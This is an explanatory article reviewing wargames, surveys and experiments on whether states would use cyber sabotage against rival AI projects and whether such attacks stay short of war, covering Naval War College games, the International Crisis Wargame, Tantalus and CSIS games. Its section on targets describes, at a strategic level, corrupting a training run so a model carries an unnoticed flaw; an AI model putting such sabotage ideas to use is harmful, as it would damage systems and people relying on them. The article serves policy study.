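# Cyber sabotage of rival AI projects in wargames: how often players choose it and whether it stays short of war

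## What counts as cyber sabotage of an AI project, and where does it sit between peace and war?

Cyber sabotage of an AI project is a cyber operation meant to delay, damage or corrupt a rival's work on artificial intelligence. A state might try it if it saw a competitor nearing a decisive AI lead, an advantage large enough to dominate rivals lastingly. The attacker would hope to slow the competitor down at less risk than a war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers, relies on the threat of such sabotage.

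Governments have little experience of contests over AI projects, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people play the sides in a conflict and their choices change what happens next. How often players launch cyber attacks on a rival's AI project, and whether the conflict stays short of war when they do, depend a good deal on how one defines sabotage and war, and on who decided what happened in the game.

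### How a wargame works

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern wargame in the 1820s, but there is still no single accepted definition, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). In its own definition, the ministry stresses that players' decisions shape events, which then shape their next decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, told Jonathan Movroydis in an interview that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Researchers have begun to simulate crises in which language models play every side, but Panda and Reddie argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) that these experiments yield data about language models, not people.

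A wargame usually proceeds in turns. The organizers (the control team, or "white cell") tell each team what has just happened in the scenario, and the teams discuss it and decide what to do. The control team then works out how those decisions interact and writes the situation that opens the next turn. A turn can cover a few minutes or several years. Longer turns suit subjects like AI research, where an attack may aim only to delay a project by half a year.

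In a wargame, adjudication means deciding whether an action succeeds and what it causes. Suppose a team orders its hackers to slow a rival's project. In what the UK Ministry of Defence calls free adjudication, an experienced facilitator decides the result. In rigid adjudication, the result follows a rulebook, which might set a 60% chance of success, rolled on dice, and a fixed delay of four months. In semi-rigid adjudication, the facilitator can overrule the dice. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators agree on an outcome.

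Whatever the method, the game has to settle whether the attack worked, how much time the project lost, whether the victim noticed, and whether it knows who was responsible, all before the victim chooses a response. A mild reply from a team that believes it lost two weeks to a software fault is poor evidence of how a government would respond to an attack that it knew had set its project back a year. The control team can also decide political reactions. Schneider told Movroydis that in the 1964 Sigma games, in which senior US officials played out a war in Vietnam, the control team decided how well strategic bombing worked and how the American public reacted to it.

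Games differ in how much they leave to such rulings. In a seminar game, experts discuss a situation, make decisions and then face the consequences, mostly under free adjudication. A tabletop exercise is a short discussion-based game of this kind, run by a facilitator. Facilitators also run Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI. A matrix game adds some structure by requiring a player to give reasons why an action would succeed. Opponents may then give reasons why it would not, and a ruling follows. A discussion is not a wargame if no participant's choices affect what happens.

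Rule-based games replace the facilitator's judgment with fixed procedures, and experimental games add a control group. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that does both. Three fictional countries compete for territory and resources over five rounds. In each round the players signal where they might act, then act one at a time, then count their gains and losses. To test whether smaller, more specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, the researchers randomly assigned players to a control group with only traditional nuclear weapons or a treatment group that also had the specialized ones. With everything else equal, a difference in nuclear use between the groups must come from the weapons or from chance, and with enough games chance is an unlikely explanation. The first campaign produced 479 usable games, 447 of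 them online.

SIGNAL's fixed rules allowed it to be played 479 times, which no facilitator could manage with a seminar game, but they also limit what players can discover. Its cyberattack disables infrastructure only temporarily, so players could not find out whether lasting cyber damage would have provoked a worse response.

Most games have no such numbers. Schneider told Movroydis that Pentagon games tend to be one-off or annual events, and that they usually leave a polished summary for the sponsor without the raw record of moves. She and her coauthors do collect such data. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), for instance, had 580 players. A count of choices across repeated games is stronger evidence than a facilitator's impression of what players tend to do, or a reader's inference from either. Published work on AI races contains more impressions and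 inferences than one would like.

### The escalation ladder

The best-known image in the study of crises is the escalation ladder, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn presented in *On Escalation* (1965). An escalation ladder ranks hostile moves from mild to all-out war, and each step is a rung. Kahn's had forty-four rungs and six thresholds, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). It starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Kahn called the lowest three rungs subcrisis maneuvering, which involves diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, according to the magazine Prospect.

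In a selection of his writings from the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the escalation ladder a "methodological device" and denies that any path up it is inevitable. He describes escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match the effort, so what holds a state back is mostly fear of the reply rather than the difficulty of the step itself. This fits cyber sabotage well, because the operation may be fairly cheap and the main danger to the attacker is how the victim responds.

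Kahn thought the threshold between using and not using nuclear weapons was uniquely clear, and that states can seldom restore such a threshold once they break it. Cyber operations have no comparably clear threshold. Kahn's escalation ladder predates them, so later analysts have had to decide where to place them on it.

An operation can reasonably be called "sub-war" if nobody dies, the attacker can deny involvement, the effects are reversible, and no one openly uses force. Ordinary cyber operations tend to meet these conditions. According to the National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a cyberattack's direct effects are often reversible within a short time, while a bombed building has to be rebuilt, and an attacker can hide its identity far more easily than after a significant physical strike. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive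 Technology* also places most cyber operations to date below the threshold of armed conflict.

An attack on an AI project is hard to classify on at least two parts of the test, reversibility and deaths. A laboratory can restore its files but not the months it lost, which may matter more in a close race. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a gap of several months in AI capability could confer a massive strategic advantage. If so, an attack can do a government irreversible harm even if its engineers can repair the damage. The National Academies stress that a cyberattack's indirect effects, on the people and machines that rely on the target, usually matter more than the direct ones, and that planners often cannot predict them. An attack meant to kill no one may therefore still cause deaths.

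The two sides may also disagree about which rung an attack belongs on. States have not made their red lines on AI clear, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. An attacker could see a two-month delay as a nuisance while the victim sees it as a lasting strategic defeat. The ladder helps describe that disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

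### Three targets

A **training run** is the long computation in which a model learns from data. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An attacker may want to delay the developer by forcing it to repeat the work, or may want the run to finish with a flaw in the model. A flaw can serve the attacker in two ways, which conflict because one requires that the developer not notice it. An unnoticed flaw passes into whatever the rival state uses the model for. If the developer notices or merely suspects a flaw, staff lose trust in their work, must check everything, and may throw away a sound model because they cannot prove it is sound.

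**Data centers** hold the specialized chips that do the computing. Training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of these chips, vast amounts of electricity and elaborate cooling, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. An attacker who targets a data center wants to reduce the rival's computing capacity. The same buildings are increasingly used to run finished models for customers and to do research, so an outage may hurt many people who have no part in the race. An outage is also harder to hide than a spoiled experiment.

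**Research networks** are the internal systems on which a project's staff write code, record results and share plans. Disrupting them delays the project, and can also make staff doubt their results or suspect one another of letting the intruder in. Sabotage and espionage are hardest to tell apart in these networks because they also hold the secrets a spy would want.

### Sabotage, espionage and kinetic attack

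*Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of a 2009 National Academies study of US policy, distinguishes cyberattack from cyber espionage by effect. A cyberattack makes a system unavailable or untrustworthy. Cyber espionage, which the chapter calls cyberexploitation, takes information out and leaves the system working, ideally without the user noticing. In an AI race, espionage helps the thief advance, while sabotage slows the rival.

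The most valuable target for a spy is a model's weights, since whoever copies them has the model. Their size gives them some protection, because terabytes of data are impossible to memorize and difficult to copy covertly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* contrasts weights with ideas, which a person can simply remember.

A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a drone strike, which the victim won't mistake for a software fault. The National Academies exclude missiles, sledgehammers and satchel charges from cyberattack even when the target is a computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages.

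Sources use "sabotage" differently, so it is worth checking what each one means. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists cyberattacks and sabotage as separate threats to data centers, while discussions of AI races often use "sabotage" for anything from corrupting a file to launching a missile. A tally that combines cyber and physical attacks cannot show whether players prefer the quieter cyber option.

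Theft and sabotage are easy to define separately but much harder for a victim to tell apart, because both begin with the same break-in and differ only in what the intruder does once inside. The National Academies warn that a target may therefore mistake one for the other and make a bad decision. A laboratory that finds a foreign intruder in its research network halfway through a training run may not know whether the intruder came to copy the plans, to spoil the run, or to do the first now and the second later. Sometimes the intruder's own government will not have decided yet. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a study that found all of the new US data centers for AI vulnerable to Chinese spying. If that finding is right, a saboteur could use some of the same weaknesses.

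A laboratory that stops a training run to look for tampering loses time even if the intruder changed nothing, so caution alone can delay a project as sabotage would.

### Two kinds of restraint

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, an analysis of games at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, separates two findings. It distinguishes restraint in use, which is players' reluctance to launch cyberattacks, from restraint in response, which is victims' reluctance to answer a cyberattack with something worse. The common claim that wargames show cyberattacks to be "restrained" or "not escalatory" conflates the two.

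Attackers may show restraint in launching sabotage even if victims show none in responding, and the reverse is also possible. If players launch freely and victims don't retaliate, an AI race would see a lot of sabotage and little war. Sabotage would be rare, but each case dangerous, if players seldom launch and victims retaliate hard. There is even a slight tension between the two kinds of restraint, because players who hold back for fear of escalation expect retaliation that restrained victims don't carry out.

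Restraint in use and restraint in response are also hard to measure, for different reasons. Restraint in use depends on what counts as an attack. Schneider told Movroydis that American players of every background open with what she calls a throat-clearing move: some intelligence work, covert operations, perhaps "a little cyber thing here or there". That is an experienced game designer's impression, not a count, and it leaves open whether the cyber activity involves theft, damage or just looking around. Restraint in response can't be observed unless a player attacks or the control team writes an attack into the scenario. The victim must also know that an attack took place, because a team that blames its engineers for a failed training run isn't choosing to hold back.

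### A crisis in five moves

Imagine two rival states, Norland and Veska. Norland's top laboratory has begun a training run that Veska's government expects to give Norland a decisive AI lead.

1. Veska publicly demands a halt and recalls its ambassador. This belongs on Kahn's lowest rungs, among the gestures and declarations.
2. Veskan intelligence officers enter the laboratory's research network and copy the plans for the run. This is cyber espionage, higher than diplomacy and well below war. Norland's security staff find traces of the intrusion, cannot tell what it was for, and pause the run for a week to check.
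3. Veska corrupts the run, which costs Norland two months, and denies everything. Nobody is hurt and the laboratory can restore its files, so this is cyber sabotage on a sub-war rung, though Norland's president, looking at the calendar, may not see it that way.
4. Norland, now sure of the culprit, shuts down Veska's largest data center by cyber means and announces that it has done so. Hospitals that rent computing there lose their records for a day, and two patients die. No one has fired a shot, but the deaths and the open admission put this at the very top of the sub-war rungs, or past them.
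5. Veska fires missiles at a Norlandic data center. This is a kinetic attack and an open use of force, and the crisis has crossed into war.

Restraint in use would have ended the sequence after the second move. Restraint in response would have ended it after the third.

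## What did earlier wargames find about cyberattacks in a crisis?

The games in this section put players in an international crisis, usually over territory, and let them use cyberattacks alongside diplomacy, sanctions and armed force. None involved an AI project. There is little evidence from real crises. Rival states constantly hack each other without going to war, but the Institute for Defense Analyses points out that we can't infer from this what would happen if they launched cyber operations in the middle of a crisis.

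### Six games with US officials

The idea that cyberattacks seldom escalate a crisis comes largely from six Naval War College games that Schneider reviewed in a 2017 paper, *Cyber and Crisis Escalation*. She summarized the results in 2018. Each game gave 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders a crisis to resolve using any instrument of national power. The adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis changed between games, as did the available cyber capabilities, which became more complex as the real ones developed.

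Players' use of those capabilities hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack or even an information campaign that relied on hacking. They repeatedly said they held back because they feared escalation, and some thought a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

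Players in these games held back from cyberattacks until the fighting was under way, so the games give little support to the hope that a state would turn to cyber sabotage instead of fighting. A team that behaved this way in an AI race would leave the rival's training run alone until war had begun.

Players showed even more restraint in responding to cyberattacks. In all six games the adversary launched large cyberattacks, some with what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries", and no American team retaliated for them. The organizers had told the players who was responsible, so doubts about attribution cannot explain this restraint. One player said that cyber is "different psychologically". The American teams did launch cyberattacks later, and in a war it may be hard to tell which attack is a response to which. But Schneider found no case in which a cyberattack was itself the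 reason for retaliating.

Schneider counts results by game, and there were only six games, though hundreds of people took part. All the players were on the American side and had the world's strongest conventional forces to fall back on. In the one game that broke the pattern of restraint in using cyberattacks, the American team's leader chose to "escalate to dominate", with early cyberattacks on domestic and military targets followed by a large conventional offensive. Schneider takes this as a sign that much depends on a leader's appetite for risk. The game also shows that leaders can use early cyberattacks to prepare for war as well as to avoid it.

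### When the target is a nuclear arsenal

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider and colleagues, describes the International Crisis Wargame, in which some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. That is about as valuable a target as a cyber operation could have. One might object to the results above because the players had nothing to attack that mattered as much as a decisive AI lead, but that objection doesn't apply to this game.

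The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team played the cabinet of "Our State", which disputes a border region with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbor called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the region and declares that it now rules there. In the second, Other State has invaded Our State and is considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen types of action, and the players then answered surveys individually.

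No opposing team responded to these plans, and no one adjudicated them. The second scenario began the same way whatever a team had done in the first. This let the researchers compare teams directly, but it also means the exercise barely meets the usual definition of a wargame.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had an *exploit*, a way to attack the computer systems through which Other State commands its nuclear forces. Another had a *vulnerability*, meaning that, according to their intelligence services, Other State could attack their systems in the same way. A third had both, and a control group had neither. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. The attack would probably succeed, it would prevent nuclear launches for an unknown length of time, and the victim might eventually work out who was behind it.

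The designers made this cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, so that if it didn't change players' behavior, they could rule out cyber operations as a major influence on the crisis. The results for the four groups show that it did change players' behavior.

| Group | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons, second scenario |
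|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | about half the rate above | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | had none | had none | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | had none | had none | 28% | 0% |

Most teams handled the first scenario with diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and none used nuclear weapons. But 40% included cyberattacks on military targets, and 30% included them on civilian targets. These teams were already quicker to use cyberattacks than the officials at the Naval War College, who mostly waited for conventional strikes first.

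In the second scenario, teams with an exploit showed almost no restraint in using it. A little over 30% of the teams *without* one also planned to attack Other State's nuclear command, even though they had no information suggesting that such an attack was possible. Many of these teams built their plan around it. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and it is hard to interpret it any other way. Players were much more skeptical of the same technology when it threatened them. Some teams planned to patch their own vulnerability, although they had read in the handout that nobody knew how.

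Teams with an exploit also behaved more dangerously in other ways. Nearly 90% of them put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, compared with 81% of all teams, and only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% and 11% are roughly six teams and three, so few that the difference could easily be chance. The difference between about nine teams with an exploit and none without one is less likely to be chance.

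Players often described the exploit as less escalatory because it was covert and they might be able to deny it. But the most common reason they gave for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and for many teams that was part of a larger assault. A team could therefore choose the exploit because it seemed mild and then use it to prepare for air strikes. Forty-three teams wrote plans for the second scenario that explicitly aimed to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty of them discussed using the cyber exploit for this, nineteen more combined it with attacks by other means, and only four left it out.

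This part of the older research bears most directly on AI sabotage. A government that believed it could disable a rival's most important project might do so instead of going to war, or it might conclude that the rival was now weak enough to attack in other ways. The game supports the second possibility more than the first, though its players already faced an invasion, unlike a government watching a rival's training run.

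**Fear of a cyberattack** had the opposite effect. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. In the first scenario, 23% of players with both an exploit and a vulnerability said the vulnerability held back their use of cyber operations. By the second scenario, the vulnerability no longer deterred cyberattacks, and several teams argued for striking the enemy's systems because their own were exposed.

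The game provides much less evidence about restraint in response, because neither scenario included a cyberattack on the players' own state. A few teams did plan for one. Some gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or proposed automating the launch. One team out of 115 ordered those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on its command systems succeeded, and planned to tell Other State about the order. This was a threat rather than an act, but it contrasts sharply with the Naval War College teams that did not respond to any cyberattack.

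Evidence comparing experts with novices is limited. About 15% of players called themselves technical or policy experts on cyber issues, and 16% had similar nuclear expertise. More than half of all players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 18% were students or at entry level. Experts in both fields used the exploit, as did students and ordinary citizens, but Schneider and colleagues left a detailed comparison to later research. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, Schneider said that cyber and nuclear experts play crises very similarly, though cyber experts differ in details such as calling up reservists to strengthen defenses at home. Her summary comes without published figures, but it gives no reason to think that the results come from amateurs' mistakes.

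The survey also asked players what they would have done against a stronger or weaker opponent. In both scenarios, and for both kinds of opponent, at least 40% thought they would have used more cyber activity, though they were guessing about a game they did not play. An AI race would test this, since the fear is that the two sides will soon be unequal.

In an earlier article on the series, *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022) asked whether players use cyber operations as a substitute for other means, as support for them, or as something new alongside them. Players used them mainly to shape narratives as a complement to diplomacy before war broke out, and mainly to support military operations after the fighting escalated. Cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence of the crises.

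The 2022 article covers cyber operations of all kinds, many of them minor, while the 2023 article isolates an unusually powerful attack on a vital target, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other. An average across many small operations can show little effect even when one type is dangerous. Both articles draw on the same series of games, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. The series eventually reached more than 600 players, according to the Hoover Institution, which has ended data collection.

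### Officers, students and the public

Another line of research compares people's choices with and without cyber options. It began with games for more than 100 military officers and university students, which the political scientists Benjamin Jensen and David Banks described on the politics blog The Monkey Cage (2018). In "Island Intercept", players represented China or the United States in a dispute in the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Players on the Chinese side tended to wait, using cyber espionage and other intelligence work to learn what the Americans intended.

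The researchers described this pattern but gave no count of moves. To get numbers, they turned the scenario into an online survey of 800 people. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations.

A second game, "Netwar", was less reassuring. Its players represented a government, a paramilitary organization, a multinational company or a network of hackers and activists inside a weak and corrupt state. Government players tended to use cyberattacks against the domestic opposition, which in turn used leaks to blackmail the government. In a follow-up survey, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time and democracies 18%. Restraint in using cyberattacks may therefore depend on which government a player represents. The Naval War College games could not show this because Schneider's results all concern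 American teams.

Jensen then worked with Brandon Valeriano on a larger study, the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). The pollster YouGov surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel and got 2,993 usable responses. Respondents advised Green, a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with Purple, an old rival that also had nuclear weapons and had similar regional forces. Each respondent saw one of four versions of the survey and recommended that Green de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate. A cyber incident triggered the crisis in two versions, and two versions included cyber operations among the possible responses.

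| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in every country. In the pooled published counts for all three countries, 10.5% of respondents escalated when a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and 10.3% when it had not. This supports the claim that cyberattacks aren't unusually provocative, but it does not show that people respond to them more mildly, because respondents were reluctant to escalate whatever the trigger. That is a weaker result than the silence of the Naval War College teams.

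Jensen and Valeriano argue that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without using force. The survey's best evidence for this comes from Americans who chose a proportional response. Of those without cyber options, 110 recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 in a group of almost the same size that had cyber options. Most of the cyber measures people chose were also mild. Of the 651 respondents who had cyber options and chose a proportional response, 363 wanted to strengthen Green's cyber defenses and 54 wanted to deface websites.

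But the overall share of people who chose to escalate was almost the same with cyber options (10.4%) as without (10.3%). Of the 156 people who had cyber options and escalated, 24 Russians and 8 Americans chose to attack the rival's nuclear command systems, which was the most popular cyber choice among the Russians. These numbers are small, but like the teams in the International Crisis Wargame, these people chose the most sensitive target available.

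*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) gives the offramp idea more support. It reports experimental wargames between equally strong rivals that randomly varied the crisis trigger and the cyber options. Participants who had cyber options took fewer escalatory steps than those without them, because they substituted cyber operations for conventional actions. This held whether or not the crisis had begun with a cyberattack. The results differ from the 2019 totals, perhaps partly because the earlier survey counted a show of force as a proportional response rather than as escalation.

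These studies have more participants than the Naval War College games, but the 2019 survey requires less of them. Respondents can choose "de-escalate" at home without having to persuade colleagues, and Purple never responds to their choice. The survey therefore measures a first reaction, while a long contest over AI would involve many later ones.

### Newer games

Three publications from 2025 and 2026 add to this evidence, but they support different conclusions. None of them repeats an earlier game, so they are not strict replications.

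The largest of these wargames is Tantalus, an experimental game from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and its university partners. *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Three players, each running a country, spend limited resources on improving their own country or on attacking the others with cyber, kinetic or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have less predictable effects than the alternatives, and the game can hide the attacker's identity for several rounds. Players can also spend resources to threaten a rival, which gives them an advantage in retaliating if the rival attacks anyway.

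*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports the results of 394 games with 1,090 players. The data are a little older than the article, since Sandia Lab News had already reported the 394 games in 2024. Players choose an action, see any threats against them, and can then change their minds before acting. This lets researchers observe when a threat stops an attack, which is almost impossible in real life.

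Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as they stopped planned conventional attacks, but players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack. Booth and Reddie suspect that players had resigned themselves to being hacked. Making fewer threats resembles restraint in response, but a player who makes no threat may still retaliate, and the article gives no retaliation rates. The article suggests that some of the calm in earlier games was a habit that players could drop, and that a clear warning might protect an AI project better than its owner expects.

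The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested restraint in response more directly. Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, and her two coauthors describe three games in which senior experts played members of the US cabinet after a deadly cyberattack on American soil:

- **Russia, probably:** an attack on the electrical grid in winter led indirectly to a few deaths. Private security firms disagreed about the culprit, and US intelligence had not reached a conclusion.
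- **China, with low confidence:** an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people and killed some of them, while China blockaded Taiwan and attacked its defenses.
- **Iran, with high confidence:** an attack on the Hoover Dam killed thousands.

The Iran group called for military strikes at once, and some participants discussed overthrowing the regime. The other two groups were much more careful. The Russia group considered moves such as targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa or sending an aircraft carrier to the region, and even these met objections. The organizers then asked each group whether the country was at war. All but one participant said yes in the Iran game, as did nine of eleven in the China game and six of ten in the Russia game.

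Those votes require careful interpretation. The China group was also responding to an assault on Taiwan, and participants didn't seem to regard the poisoning alone as war. In the Russia game, a majority thought the country was at war, but the group still looked for ways to avoid fighting. All three groups agreed that the United States had to retaliate at least by cyber means, unlike in the Naval War College games, where nobody did.

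Deaths at home are the obvious explanation, but the games can't establish it, because Iran caused the most deaths, was the attacker identified with the most certainty and was also the weakest opponent. Harding and her coauthors acknowledge this and would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate the causes. When the organizers asked about the attacker's intent, most participants in all three games said it didn't matter. An attacker who meant only to delay an AI project but accidentally shut down a hospital might therefore gain little by explaining that the harm was unintended.

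*Playing the Future* (Curry, 2026) also partly conflicts with the older findings about restraint in using cyber weapons. It draws on years of cyber wargames that replay real conflicts, such as the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and on Ukraine from 2014. Curry found that players feel pressure to use cyber weapons early, because defenders tighten their security as soon as hostilities begin and an attacker's weapons lose value with each turn. Players also tended to be too optimistic about how quickly they could develop new attacks.

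Curry describes a 2025 game in which North Korea encouraged its opponents to expect only crude cyberattacks. It then disrupted South Korean and Japanese military computers through access it had secretly prepared, and gained a brief advantage in battle. Curry is an experienced game designer, but his article is an opinion piece and does not include a count of how often players struck first. His account is compatible with Schneider's finding, because his players were hurrying at the start of a conflict, while hers were holding back before one. An AI race might combine the two situations, because even without a war, a saboteur could fear losing access to the rival's network before the training run ended.

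### Restraint in use and in response

Only some of these studies test both kinds of restraint. The two in which American officials or senior experts faced serious cyberattacks had opposite results.

| Study | Type of evidence | Restraint in use | Restraint in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider, Naval War College games | Count of six games | Strong before war: in five games, cyberattacks came only after conventional strikes | Very strong: no American team retaliated for a cyberattack |
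| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Count of 115 teams' plans | Weak for a high-stakes target: 82% to 92% of teams with an exploit used it in the graver crisis | No direct test; one team planned nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack on its nuclear command |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2022 | Analysis of the same game series | Partial: mostly narrative-shaping before war and military support during it | No direct test; little effect on overall violence |
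| The Monkey Cage | Researchers' description of games, plus survey counts | Fairly strong: 18% chose offensive cyber operations in the first survey, but 35% did for authoritarian governments | No separate result |
| Atlantic Council | Survey of 2,993 people | Mixed: mostly mild cyber measures, with a few attacks on nuclear command | Moderate: about 10% escalated, with or without a cyber trigger |
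| Jensen and colleagues | Experimental wargames | No clear restraint: players used cyber options in place of more escalatory ones | Moderate: cyber options reduced escalation |
| Booth and Reddie | Count across 394 games | Depends on threats, which stopped cyberattacks about as often as conventional ones | Suggestive: players seldom threatened punishment for cyberattacks |
| Harding | Three games, with votes and discussion | No test: the scenario supplied the attack | Weak against Iran after thousands of deaths; stronger against Russia and China |
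| Curry | Game designer's impressions | Weak once a conflict begins | No separate result |

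## Why do players treat cyberattacks as less escalatory, and is the finding sound?

In the Naval War College games, officials feared that cyberattacks would cause escalation but did not retaliate for them, so it matters whether an explanation covers the attacker or the victim. Most of the proposed mechanisms explain why victims respond with restraint. The main one that gives attackers a reason to hold back is doubt that the weapon will work.

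Researchers disagree about whether victims respond to the type of attack or to the damage it does. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) contrast these "means-based" and "effects-based" theories in *Responding to Uncertainty*. Under the means-based theory, victims will react mildly to a cyberattack even when it does as much harm as a bomb. Under the effects-based theory, cyberattacks have caused little escalation only because they have done little harm, and a very harmful one would bring the usual retaliation.

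### The firebreak

In the study of escalation, a firebreak is a gap between kinds of weapon that conflicts seldom cross. The argument for a firebreak between cyberattacks and physical force is that a cyberattack produces no explosion, so it frightens people less than a bomb that does the same damage. The public then demands less force, which leaves leaders free to respond with sanctions or a cyberattack of their own, and the conflict never reaches physical force.

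Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested part of this argument in a survey experiment, published in 2019 as "Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains". They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, according to their earlier summary for the political science site Good Authority. Each person read about one attack on American infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine versions, all involving a US power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Every kind of damage appeared with every kind of weapon, so the researchers could compare responses to different weapons that caused the same damage.

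When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one.

This is good evidence that the means of attack matters, but 42% is a lot of support for airstrikes. The firebreak in this survey is a 13-point drop in support, and that figure is rough. If the nine groups were about equal in size, some 120 people read each version, so each percentage could be off by about nine points in either direction.

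How long the discount would last depends partly on its cause. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none has happened. If so, the discount could disappear after the first one. They also suggest more durable reasons: the attacker is harder to identify, deaths from a failed power grid come days later, and there are no bombs to see. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reports another reason from the published article. People often feared that the United States would suffer more than its rivals in a long cyberwar because it depends more on the internet. This is caution about their own country's weaknesses, and people in a less exposed country might not share it. *Responding to Uncertainty* also cites earlier research that found similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism,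 which casts doubt on the idea that cyberattacks are less frightening.

People with military training fairly often choose to answer a cyberattack with physical force. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a scenario in which an attack in Somalia caused twelve casualties, four of them American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no known sponsor. The cadets then chose one of eight responses. A third of those who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force.

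By the researchers' coding, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of that gap comes from the measure, since more of the possible responses count as escalation when the initial attack is less severe. Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this by comparing the results with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, while random choice would have produced 43%. But cadets were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the harshest option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed one. The firebreak seems to limit the severity of the response more than it prevents escalation.

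### Deaths and damage

A simpler explanation is that cyberattacks rarely kill anyone. Deaths make people angry and want revenge, and a government can respond mildly when its public isn't demanding revenge.

For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) showed 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation. They identify anger as the link between seeing the attack and wanting to retaliate.

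Both this finding and the firebreak survey's can be true, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Kreps and Schneider compared cyberattacks with bombs at the same death toll, while Shandler and colleagues found that killing people changes how the public responds to a cyberattack. If both are true, a lethal cyberattack would provoke a much stronger response than a harmless one, though a somewhat weaker response than an equally lethal bombing.

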